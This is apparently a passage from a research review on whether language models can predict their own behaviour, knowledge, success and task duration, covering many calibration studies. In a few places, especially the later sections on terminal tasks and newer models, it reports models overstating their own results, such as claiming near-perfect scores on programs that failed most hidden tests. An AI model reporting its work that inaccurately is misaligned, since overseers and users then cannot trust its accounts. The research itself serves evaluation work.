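In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) linked statements to behaviour more closely. They turned 155 items from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into statements about advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that other people should do so. From each statement they generated scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two options, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. After three people checked every scenario, 2,262 remained. Each of 25 models gave 20 short replies per scenario and had to recommend one option.

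All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The comparison used only scenarios that divided people, so that models could not follow an obvious social norm. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a self-rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply a particular rate of impulsive advice in difficult dilemmas. The models were also told to choose one option, which ruled out the cautious reply that many would otherwise give.

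Comparing rankings avoids having to match the two scales. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not consistently mean more advice in line with it, and for several traits the trend was negative. The paper presents these results as charts without correlation coefficients, so the size of the gap cannot be compared with Contreras's. The behaviour it measured was also advice to other people, which may differ from what a model does when it acts by itself.

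### Do models that know their behaviour also know their knowledge?

A model could be good at predicting its answers but poor at judging whether they are right, or the reverse. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue, for example, knows that they know it but can't say it. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman tested both skills on the same models, using two games that rely on the models' choices instead of their stated confidence.

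In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The main score is the correlation between the model's choice to answer or delegate and whether it had answered the same question correctly when Ackerman asked it earlier. Most of the 11 models did better than chance, but no score exceeded .32, and some of the correlation could come from visible clues such as the length of the question. After controlling for several such clues, Ackerman still found a significant relation on all four question sets for Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

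The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question it answered in an earlier conversation, learns that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It can't see the earlier answer, so it can avoid repeating it only by working out what it would have said. Some answers change just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this by telling the model instead that its answer had been lost, and scored the extra changes:

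score = (change rate in the game − change rate after a lost answer) / (100% − change rate after a lost answer)

If a model changes 10% of its answers after a loss and 30% in the game, its score is 20/90, or 22%. The best models scored only about a quarter of the maximum.

A model could also change more answers by choosing at random. Ackerman checked this in the four models that provide token probabilities. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it picked its original second choice 57% of the time on one question set and 71% on the other, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the three remaining options. Its choices also became more decisive in the game, while those of Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became less decisive, so those two models may have changed their answers by adding randomness. Ackerman concludes that the evidence for self-prediction is strongest for GPT-4.1, although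 it was one of the weaker models at judging its knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a paper based on both games, describes these abilities as limited and dependent on context.

GPT-4.1's results suggest that a model can be good at one of the two skills without being good at the other, but one model is weak evidence, particularly as most of the others could not take the check on randomness. None of these studies reports a correlation across models between judging one's knowledge and predicting one's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's data come closest to allowing one, because exam accuracy is among their nine evaluations. Predictions from the exact items were better for accuracy (.43) than for any of the other eight evaluations. But models did almost as well on accuracy when asked about AI agents in general (.40), so the .43 mostly reflects knowledge of which questions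 are hard.

Anyone could calculate the missing correlation from the published measurements, but nine distinct models are too few to settle the question. Even Cacioli's 20 models were too few to settle a similar one. A study would need roughly 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting one of .3.

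## Eliciting success estimates during long tasks with tools

An agent that fixes a bug may make dozens of tool calls, which are commands to search the code, edit a file or run a test. The agent can learn something about its chances of success from any of these calls, so a researcher can ask for an estimate at every step as well as before and after the work. Before starting, the agent can base its estimate only on the task description and perhaps a look at the files. Halfway through, it can also use error messages and abandoned attempts. At the end, it can inspect the finished fix, but usually not the tests that will determine whether the fix passes.

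The researcher also has to choose whether the success estimate comes from the working agent or a separate reviewer. The agent has its whole history in its conversation, including its reasons for each step. The reviewer, which may run on the same model, reads the record or the finished fix but didn't produce it. Studies that made different choices have reached opposite results.

### Telling foresight from difficulty and elapsed steps

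The simplest way to score stepwise estimates is to label every step with the final outcome of its attempt, pool all the steps and calculate one AUROC. This can give a high score to an agent with no foresight. Suppose that a successful attempt takes 10 steps, a failed one runs for 40, and the agent's confidence drops by one point per step whatever happens. The AUROC is .875, because three quarters of the failed attempt's steps come after the successful one has ended. Yet at every step that both attempts reach, the agent is equally confident in both, so its confidence can't be used to predict which one will fail.

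*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found the same problem in real data. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked through household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld and stated at every step how likely it was to succeed. It succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so the failed ones must have been about four times as long on average. Hathidara calculated several versions of AUROC, which differ only in which steps they compare.

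| Steps compared | Stated confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of all attempts | .740 | .817 |
| First three steps of all attempts | .689 | .499 |
| First three steps, using each task's average confidence | .825 | not reported |
| First three steps, only between attempts at the same task | .606 | not reported |
| Same step number, only between attempts at the same task | .633 | .500 |

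Over all steps, a rule that only counts steps predicts success better than the agent's confidence does. In the first three steps, the counting rule is useless, but the agent's confidence is still informative, mostly about which tasks are hard. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the AUROC of the agent's confidence fell to .606, based on the 20 tasks that had both a success and a failure.

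A user can choose tasks for an agent using estimates that reflect only how difficult each task is. To decide when to stop a failing attempt and start again, the user needs to know whether the estimates distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, and testing this requires several attempts at each task.

### Coding forecasts and paid contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments, ranging from single forecasts to long tasks. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python problems and attempted them separately. In the prompt, the researchers told the models not to solve the problem yet and warned that a wrong "yes" could lead to a very serious mistake. They also switched off hidden reasoning.

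Every model was overconfident, but most could distinguish problems they would solve from those they wouldn't better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models were still worse at distinguishing the two kinds of problem than several of the Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row, each to solve one Python problem. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the results of those the model had accepted, and the prompt told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences, designed so that the model could solve half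 the problems. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Experience changed the models' decisions more than their forecasts. After nine contracts, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's forecasts and decisions hardly changed, and it made roughly no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their ability to tell feasible from infeasible problems improved only slightly.

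The problems came from a pool of 271 that every model in the original group had solved and a pool of 193 that they had all failed. A model could therefore choose well just by recognising problems that are hard for models in general, so its profits are not evidence that it knew anything particular about itself.

#### Decisions that follow from the stated probabilities

Barkan and colleagues used the contracts to test whether models' stated probabilities agree with their choices when money is at stake. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time, from a loss of $8 to a gain of $8, and found the threshold in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. For every model, nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of the threshold. The models' choices thus followed from their stated probabilities, and went wrong mainly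 because those probabilities were too high.

The thresholds also show how much risk the models would take. A model at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, which gives

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the money it has, p is the threshold at that amount and u is the value it places on money. If only the dollars mattered, the threshold would be 50%. At a threshold of 70%, the model treats gaining a dollar as worth .30/.70, or 43%, of what it would lose by dropping a dollar. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which is why a modest fall in their forecasts could cause a large fall in the number of contracts they accepted.

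Barkan and colleagues also treat the rise of u with w in every model as a sign of rationality. That adds no evidence, because the equation produces a rising u from any thresholds between 0 and 1. The support for rationality comes from the thresholds, and this test is fairly lenient. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the decisions, and a model that accepts almost everything would pass with any low threshold. The models also wrote the probability just before the decision in the same reply, so the decision may simply follow that number.

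These features may explain why Wang and colleagues found much less agreement between stated confidence and withdrawal. Their study calculated the correct threshold from the penalty instead of fitting one, and it included penalties far larger than the reward. The contracts show that a model can make decisions consistent with its success estimates when the stakes are equal, but not that it will respond correctly to a penalty of 10 or 100.

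### Estimates after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI and five Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, it estimated the chance that it would resolve the issue with its remaining calls. After submitting its fix, it made a final judgement about whether the fix was correct.

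If an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the later steps. The comparison at each step therefore covers the same tasks, and elapsed steps can't inflate the AUROC. Without this rule, the results at step 60 would cover only the long-running tasks, which are probably harder than average. Task difficulty can still inflate the AUROC, because there was only one attempt per task to score.

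All ten models were overconfident throughout. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, distinguished successes from failures significantly better in their final judgement than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before replying were no better than those that did not.

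In the Sonnet models, AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Confidence rose quickly on tasks the agent went on to solve, which at first separated them from the rest, but it also rose slowly on tasks the agent would fail, until much of the difference had disappeared. In several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when the prompt asked them to judge the submitted fix. An agent's last estimate while working can therefore be worse than one it gives moments later in answer to a slightly different question.

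### Estimates from a separate agent

Kaddour and colleagues put the question to a separate agent running on the same model as the working one. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change 107 lines in four files on average. One agent made a forecast, others read the record of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and reviewers judged the finished fix. The table gives the mean estimate followed by the AUROC. (The mean estimates before the work and after a search for bugs come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.)

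| When | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, .62 | 64%, .64 | 99%, .53 |
| At 25% | 67%, .53 | 58%, .62 | 87%, .49 |
| At 50% | 63%, .51 | 37%, .52 | 80%, .64 |
| At 75% | 47%, .53 | 17%, .52 | 67%, .64 |
| After | 73%, .58 | 61%, .55 | 77%, .51 |
| After, told to find bugs | 61%, .55 | 47%, .64 | 62%, .57 |

Forecasts distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did in all three models, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a tidy fix and estimated 82%,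 but the fix failed.

The results are too uncertain to establish that estimates made before the work discriminate better than those made after it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from .50 to .75 before the work and from .46 to .70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it runs from .49 to .78 before and from .42 to .67 after. Three differences in the same direction would arise by chance one time in four if the models' results were independent, and they may not be, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks. On single-step questions, judgements after answering usually discriminated a little better than forecasts, so which does better may depend on the kind of task.

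Drops in confidence during a task were mostly uninformative about whether the attempt would succeed. Confidence fell on 71% of the tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, but average confidence in attempts that would succeed stayed within 5 points of average confidence in attempts that would fail. For Claude, the fall was slightly larger on successful attempts (46 points against 38). A user who stopped the agent whenever confidence dropped would have stopped successful attempts at least as often as failing ones.

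Averaging the forecast and the ordinary review didn't clearly help either, since the review added little information. The average had an AUROC of .62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, the same as the forecast alone, and .57 for Claude Opus 4.5, lower than the forecast alone.

#### What asking for bugs changed

When the prompt told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating, all three models became less overconfident. This drop in confidence would improve calibration, but it would improve discrimination only if it were larger on the failures than on the successes.

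GPT-5.2-Codex's success estimates dropped by about the same amount on fixes that passed (11 points) as on fixes that failed (12 points). Its AUROC did not improve. The search for bugs left its ECE at .30, and recalibrating the ordinary reviews lowered ECE far more. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates dropped by 8 points on passes and 16 on failures, and its AUROC rose from .55 to .64. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates dropped by 5 and 18 points, and its AUROC rose from .51 to .57. The results for Claude and Gemini suggest that the reviewers found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

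Looking for bugs can improve a reviewer's estimate. In one case, a fix for a library catalogue added a missing field to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. The fix failed. Looking for bugs took about twice as many steps as an ordinary review and cost 52 cents per review instead of 23.

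### Why Claude's confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models grew more confident during a task, while Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's confidence fell sharply. The two studies' designs differ in nearly every way that could affect the result.

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Sonnet models up to 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
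| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| Who estimates | The working agent | A separate agent on the same model |
| When | After each tool call, with the last estimate carried forward | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
| Question | Will you resolve the issue with your remaining calls? | Is the approach sound, and are there signs of confusion? |

The set-up is more likely to be the main reason than a peculiarity of Opus 4.5, because confidence also fell in the other two models that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

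The wording of the question is one possible explanation. A prompt that mentions signs of confusion draws attention to false starts, which any long record contains. The working agent in Barkan's experiment had no such prompt, and it was also judging its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own, and this tendency could keep a working agent's estimates high.

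Kaddour and colleagues used 25 tasks to check whether models favour their own fixes. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own fixes 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated the GPT fixes higher, and those fixes were also right more often over the whole set of tasks, so ownership alone doesn't explain the ratings.

Timing may explain more than any of these. In Barkan's experiment, the average at a late step includes many tasks that the agent has already finished and believes it has solved. In Kaddour's data, the agent is still working at 75% of a run, even if it has already written most of the fix. Claude's mean estimate rises from 17% at that point to 61% once a reviewer sees the finished fix, close to the 64% before work began. Much of the conflict may therefore come from how models rate work that is still in progress.

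A researcher could settle this by pausing the same runs at the same steps, asking a copy of the working agent and a fresh reviewer the same question, and then changing the wording for both. Until someone does this, a rise or fall in the estimates can be interpreted only within the set-up that produced it.

### When confidence becomes informative

The evidence on timing is clearer for web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on 646 questions that need long searches or expert knowledge. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at each call. The researchers also ran three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence at different points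 in the run.

| Model and tasks | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, research | .58 | .59 | .63 | .85 |
| GLM-4.7, terminal | .66 | .72 | .72 | .79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | .56 | .59 | .59 | .85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, terminal | .76 | .78 | .78 | .87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | .53 | .58 | .53 | .86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, terminal | .67 | .66 | .71 | .85 |

In research tasks, an agent's confidence barely predicts the outcome until the very end. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents switching approaches. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit switch, and the average was 8.5 switches. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon doesn't predict failure. In terminal tasks, where commands leave lasting changes to files, only half the attempts contained a switch, which may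 be why early confidence predicted the outcome better there.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues measured confidence before and after the last switch in each attempt. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from .49 just before the switch to .74 five steps after it on hard questions, and from .57 to .77 on easy ones, so difficulty can't explain the whole rise. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent knows more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching. Nobody can tell during a run which switch will be the last or when the run is exactly half over.

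The wording of the prompts may also have weakened the early results. Under the main prompt, the agent estimated how likely its next step was to turn up useful information, not how likely it was to eventually succeed. Two other prompts, about whether the current path would lead to the right answer, produced the same pattern in one model on two question sets. The answers to these aren't quite forecasts of success either, since an agent could expect its current path to fail and a later one to work.

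The final estimates were informative but too high, averaging 65% with an ECE of .34. When Li and colleagues treated final confidence below 90% as a warning of failure, 88% of the warnings were correct, and the warnings caught 76% of the failures. Applied halfway through, the same rule caught nearly every failure because it flagged almost every attempt. Only 64% of those warnings were correct, close to the overall failure rate of 62%. For the same number of steps, restarting after a low-confidence final answer gave higher accuracy than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped.

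A separate observer predicted success better than the working agent halfway through the task, but not at the end. GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp attempts by GLM-4.7 and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was .68, compared with .56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7 scored .93 and the observer .81. GLM-5.1 is a newer model and was asked a different question, so its early lead may not come from being a separate observer.

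These final judgements also separate successes from failures far better than the code reviews that Kaddour and colleagues collected. This is probably because an agent that has found a person matching every clue in a question has good evidence that it succeeded, while a code fix that looks right can still fail a hidden test. The reliability of a correctness judgement after a long task therefore depends on whether the agent can check the result.

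### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara also trained Qwen2.5-7B to give better estimates. The model made six attempts at each task, and every step earned a reward that depended on the stated confidence c and the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, so exaggerating lowers the reward. For example, when the true chance is 20%, saying 20% gives an average reward of .84, while saying 80% gives .48. The training also rewarded success at the task itself. Four versions of the method added small terms that affected how spread out the confidence values were.

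On ALFWorld, ECE over all steps fell from .42 to between .05 and .12. Most of that gain came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and always guessing the success rate would also have given a low ECE. Discrimination also improved in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from .69 to between .74 and .79, compared with .71 for a control that rewarded only the correct reply format. The agent's success rate stayed about the same.

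The trained agent got better at recognising hard tasks, but not at comparing attempts at the same task. None of the four versions met the criterion that Hathidara had set in advance for a gain in these comparisons. The agent could rank tasks at its first step, before any feedback, but it did not get better at noticing that an attempt was going wrong. In a second set of text games, comparisons within tasks did improve in the first few steps, but the control for reply format did about as well, so the cause is unclear.

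Training can therefore help a small agent decide which jobs to pass on, but Hathidara's results don't yet support using the agent's confidence to decide when to abandon an attempt.

### Forecasts for terminal tasks

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) collected forecasts from one large open model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model read only the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success. The researchers compared the average estimate with the success rate over up to 32 attempts at the same task.

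| Model | Overconfidence, easier set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but not quite enough. The stronger model was less overconfident, as were the stronger Claude models in Barkan's first experiment. This comparison included only one large model, so we can't conclude that size is the cause.

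Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On the easier set it was .21 for GLM-5.2 and between .30 and .40 for the small models. A high success rate makes a low score easier to get. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 73% of its attempts, so a constant forecast of 73% would have scored .73 × .27, or about .20. The same calculation gives about .25 for Tmax-9B and .24 for Qwen3.5-9B. None of the three models scored better than a constant forecast of its average success rate. The forecasts might still be useful for ranking tasks by how likely the model is to succeed, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this.

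Forecasts and judgements failed in different ways on two tasks. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of completing one task and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but afterwards it judged 31 of the 32 successful. On the other task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

The models also differed in how well they judged finished attempts. Each model had to pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. On the easier set, random choice would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt 65% of the time and the small models 54% to 55%. They judged from a written record and could not run tests, which may have lowered all three models' success rates.

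### How long agents think they will take

Agents can also predict how long their own work will take, and these predictions can be checked against measured time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate their time on 68 tasks before starting. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The estimates tracked actual duration to some extent, with correlations of .55 for GPT-5 and .35 for GPT-4o.

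GPT-5 showed no better knowledge when asked which of two tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi chose 26 pairs that a simple rule of thumb would not solve, and GPT-5 was right on 46% of them. In 11 pairs, the task that sounded harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly only twice. It seems to have judged time by how hard the tasks sounded. Models have no direct access to their own speed, which also depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is.

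GPT-5's estimates were more accurate after it finished the tasks than before, at 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19, or 1.7 times the actual duration. GPT-4o's estimates were less accurate afterward, at 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. In a smaller test with six jobs that used tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes. It appears to give much the same estimate regardless of how long the work took.

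Newer agents still overestimate how long tasks will take them. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post about a test suite called AgentTime, reports that Claude Fable's forecasts were about 3 times too long and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 7 times too long. The errors were largest on short tasks and shrank on tasks that took several hours. An agent that overestimates both its success rate and the time it needs is too optimistic about success and too pessimistic about time, so a correction learned from one kind of forecast can't be applied to the other.

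### Newer models

The project behind that post also had agents rebuild existing programs, in a task set called ProgramBench, and then estimate their own scores. According to *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points.

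Opus 5 is a rare case of a model underrating itself, but it and Sol rated their work in answer to a separate question afterwards, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so at the end of the same turn in which they did the work. Being asked "how well did you do?" might suggest to a model that something is wrong. Sol still overrated itself when asked the same question, though, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Opus 5 also had less room to overrate itself on its best runs, such as two that it rated at 86% and that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

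*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports a similar contrast between the two developers' models. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly overconfident, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. None of the models in that audit declined to answer when they did not know. Neither study collected estimates while the agents were working, so they can't show whether these newer agents notice a failing attempt any earlier.

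## Checking whether a prediction is about the model that makes it

A model's self-predictions can agree across formats without containing any information specific to that model. Suppose a model bases its predictions only on how hard each question looks. Its stated number, its yes-or-no answer and its bets will then rank the questions in roughly the same order. They will also predict its results better than chance, because questions that look hard often are hard. But they will predict another model's results about as well, since models mostly get the same questions wrong.

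An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Models A and B answer ten questions. Both get the five easy ones right and the three hard ones wrong. Of the other two, A gets only the first right and B only the second. A forecasts a 90% chance of being right on each easy question, 50% on each of the two where the models differ, and 10% on each hard one. These forecasts have an AUROC of .98 against either model's results, because A gives the same forecast for the only two questions where those results differ.

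The control is to score the forecasts of two models, A and B, against both models' results. A's forecasts may fit A's results better than B's results only because A's results are easier to predict, and A may predict its own results better than B does only because A is the better forecaster. The forecasts are self-specific if the models' fits to their own results add up to more than their fits to each other's results. Binder and colleagues compared models' predictions of each other in both directions, while Blandfort and Pawar kept the model fixed and asked it about AI agents in general.

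### Forecasts from 20 models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared the forecasts of 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read a question, wrote a brief explanation, and answered yes or no to whether it could answer the question correctly without extra help, such as a background passage or a worked solution. Each model made one forecast per question, always choosing its most probable token.

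In their forecasts on factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Moran and Whiting treated each "yes" as a sign that a hidden score had passed a cut-off, which could differ between models. A single common factor accounted for 55% of the variation in the hidden scores on SQuAD, a reading test that they turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages, and 48% on MMLU-Pro. For mathematics and code, the data violated the method's assumptions, so those results are only exploratory.

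Moran and Whiting also checked whether the pattern common to the models' forecasts matched the pattern common to their results. They gave each question two scores, a weighted count of the models that answered yes and a weighted count of the models that succeeded, and correlated the two. The last column below includes only contested questions, where 10% to 90% of the models answered yes and 10% to 90% succeeded.

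| Question set | Questions | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, general knowledge | 1,000 | .59 | .23 |
| MMLU-Pro, exams without answer options | 1,000 | .38 | .19 |
| LegalBench, contract clauses | 1,000 | .04 | −.03 |
| MATH, competition problems | 500 | .21 | .00 |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | 1,000 | .43 | .08 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 421 | .28 | .15 |

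The correlation was bound to fall somewhat, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation. But the models' shared estimate of difficulty only weakly predicted success on the questions that some models got right and others got wrong, and on contracts it did not predict success at all.

#### Pairwise calibration

The next test was whether, when two models A and B make different forecasts, their results differ in the same direction. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration. For each question, they subtract B's forecast from A's (counting yes as 1 and no as 0) and B's result from A's (counting right as 1 and wrong as 0). They then correlate the two differences across questions.

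| Question | A's forecast and result | B's forecast and result | Difference in forecasts | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, right | No, wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | No, wrong | Yes, right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Yes, right | Yes, right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No, wrong | No, wrong | 0 | 0 |

The measure is Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation from −1 to +1 that adjusts for ties. In this invented example it is 1, because each model is more confident than the other exactly where it does better. Swapping the two forecasts for question 2, so that A predicts yes and B predicts no, still leaves each model's forecasts right on three of the four questions, but τ-b falls to 0. A model's forecasts can therefore be mostly right and still give no information about where it will beat another model.

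Pairwise calibration brings the own fits and cross fits together in one number. For covariance, a simpler measure of how two quantities vary together, the relation is exact:

covariance of the differences = (A's forecasts with A's results) + (B's forecasts with B's results) − (A's forecasts with B's results) − (B's forecasts with A's results)

The average τ-b over all pairs of models was .037 on SQuAD, .025 on Omni-MATH and .072 on MATH. These values are tiny, although chance alone would rarely produce as many positive pairs as Moran and Whiting found. To see how high the values could have been, they shuffled the questions separately for each model but kept every forecast with its own result. This preserves each model's fit to its own results and removes the fit between one model's forecasts and another's results. On every set except MATH, the shuffled data gave a clearly higher average than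 the real data, so most of the models' forecasting skill was shared.

Even a small positive τ-b may not reflect self-knowledge if one model is much stronger than the other. Suppose B refuses every question, so it always predicts failure and always fails. The differences between the models then depend only on A's forecasts and results, and τ-b measures A's forecasting skill, including the part that comes from shared difficulty. Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the comparison with pairs of similar accuracy. As they narrowed the permitted gap in accuracy, the average τ-b fell to about zero on every set except MATH. Few pairs remain when the gap is narrow, so a very small self-specific signal is still possible.

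This restriction also removes a simple kind of self-knowledge that a user might value, a strong model's general awareness that it is strong, but the models seem to have had little of it. Across the 20 models, the share of questions to which a model answered yes was only weakly related to the share it got right, and a model that answered yes unusually often on one set of questions tended to do so on others.

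### Why mathematics looked like an exception

On MATH, τ-b stayed positive even between equally accurate models. Moran and Whiting traced this to the difference between models with special training in step-by-step reasoning and models without it. The median τ-b was .129 when only one model in a pair had this training. When both or neither had it, the relation was not statistically significant.

The reasoning models had often solved the problem before giving a forecast. The prompt asked for a brief explanation without forbidding a solution, and many explanations contained one. Moran and Whiting counted an explanation as a solution if it showed at least three of five signs: concluding phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words for calculation steps, numbered steps, and a length over 120 words. They checked a sample by hand but had no independent labels to test the rule against.

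When a reasoning model was paired with a non-reasoning model, the reasoning model had often attempted the problem before predicting its result, while the other model had not. This may have given the reasoning model an advantage. Kale told models not to solve the problem to prevent this. The advantage disappeared between two reasoning models, perhaps because both had attempted the problem, or because strong models rarely get different results on these problems.

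A researcher who wants forecasts made without solving the problems should therefore read the explanations as well as the verdicts, report how many explanations contain solutions, and analyse those cases separately. The cross-model control can't replace this check, because a model that solves each problem while forecasting will predict its own results better than another model's, which will look like evidence of self-knowledge.

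### Asking many models about one

A single yes or no is a coarse forecast, so Moran and Whiting chose one or two typical models for each question set and asked each for the same forecast 20 times, with some randomness in its answers. They used the share of yes answers as the model's own prediction and compared it with the average of every model's single forecast. They also trained two simple classifiers. The first used features of the question's text, such as its length, and the second also used features of the model's explanation, such as the number of hedging words. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting whether the model succeeded.

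| Question set and model | Own 20 forecasts | Average of all models | Text of the question | Question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | .62 | .75 | .54 | .66 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | .73 | .75 | .50 | .68 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | .63 | .63 | .64 | .71 |
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | .47 | .53 | .66 | .79 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | .63 | .74 | .63 | .70 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | .66 | .73 | .56 | .62 |
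| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | .59 | .66 | .54 | .54 |

The average of all models predicted success better than the model's own repeated forecasts in six of the seven cases, and the two were nearly tied on MMLU-Pro. Polling other models is therefore usually a better way to predict whether GPT-4o will solve a problem than asking GPT-4o 20 times. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no knowledge of its own limits, because averaging again helps by cancelling errors, and on MATH the average also includes forecasts from reasoning models that had already solved the problem.

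The classifier given the explanation also outperformed the model's own forecasts in four of the seven cases, though the comparison was uneven because only the classifier was trained on past results. Still, the explanations evidently contained signs of coming failure that the final yes or no didn't reflect. These signs mostly didn't carry over from one kind of question to another, since a classifier trained on one question set did little better than chance on most of the others.

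### Grammar and word prediction

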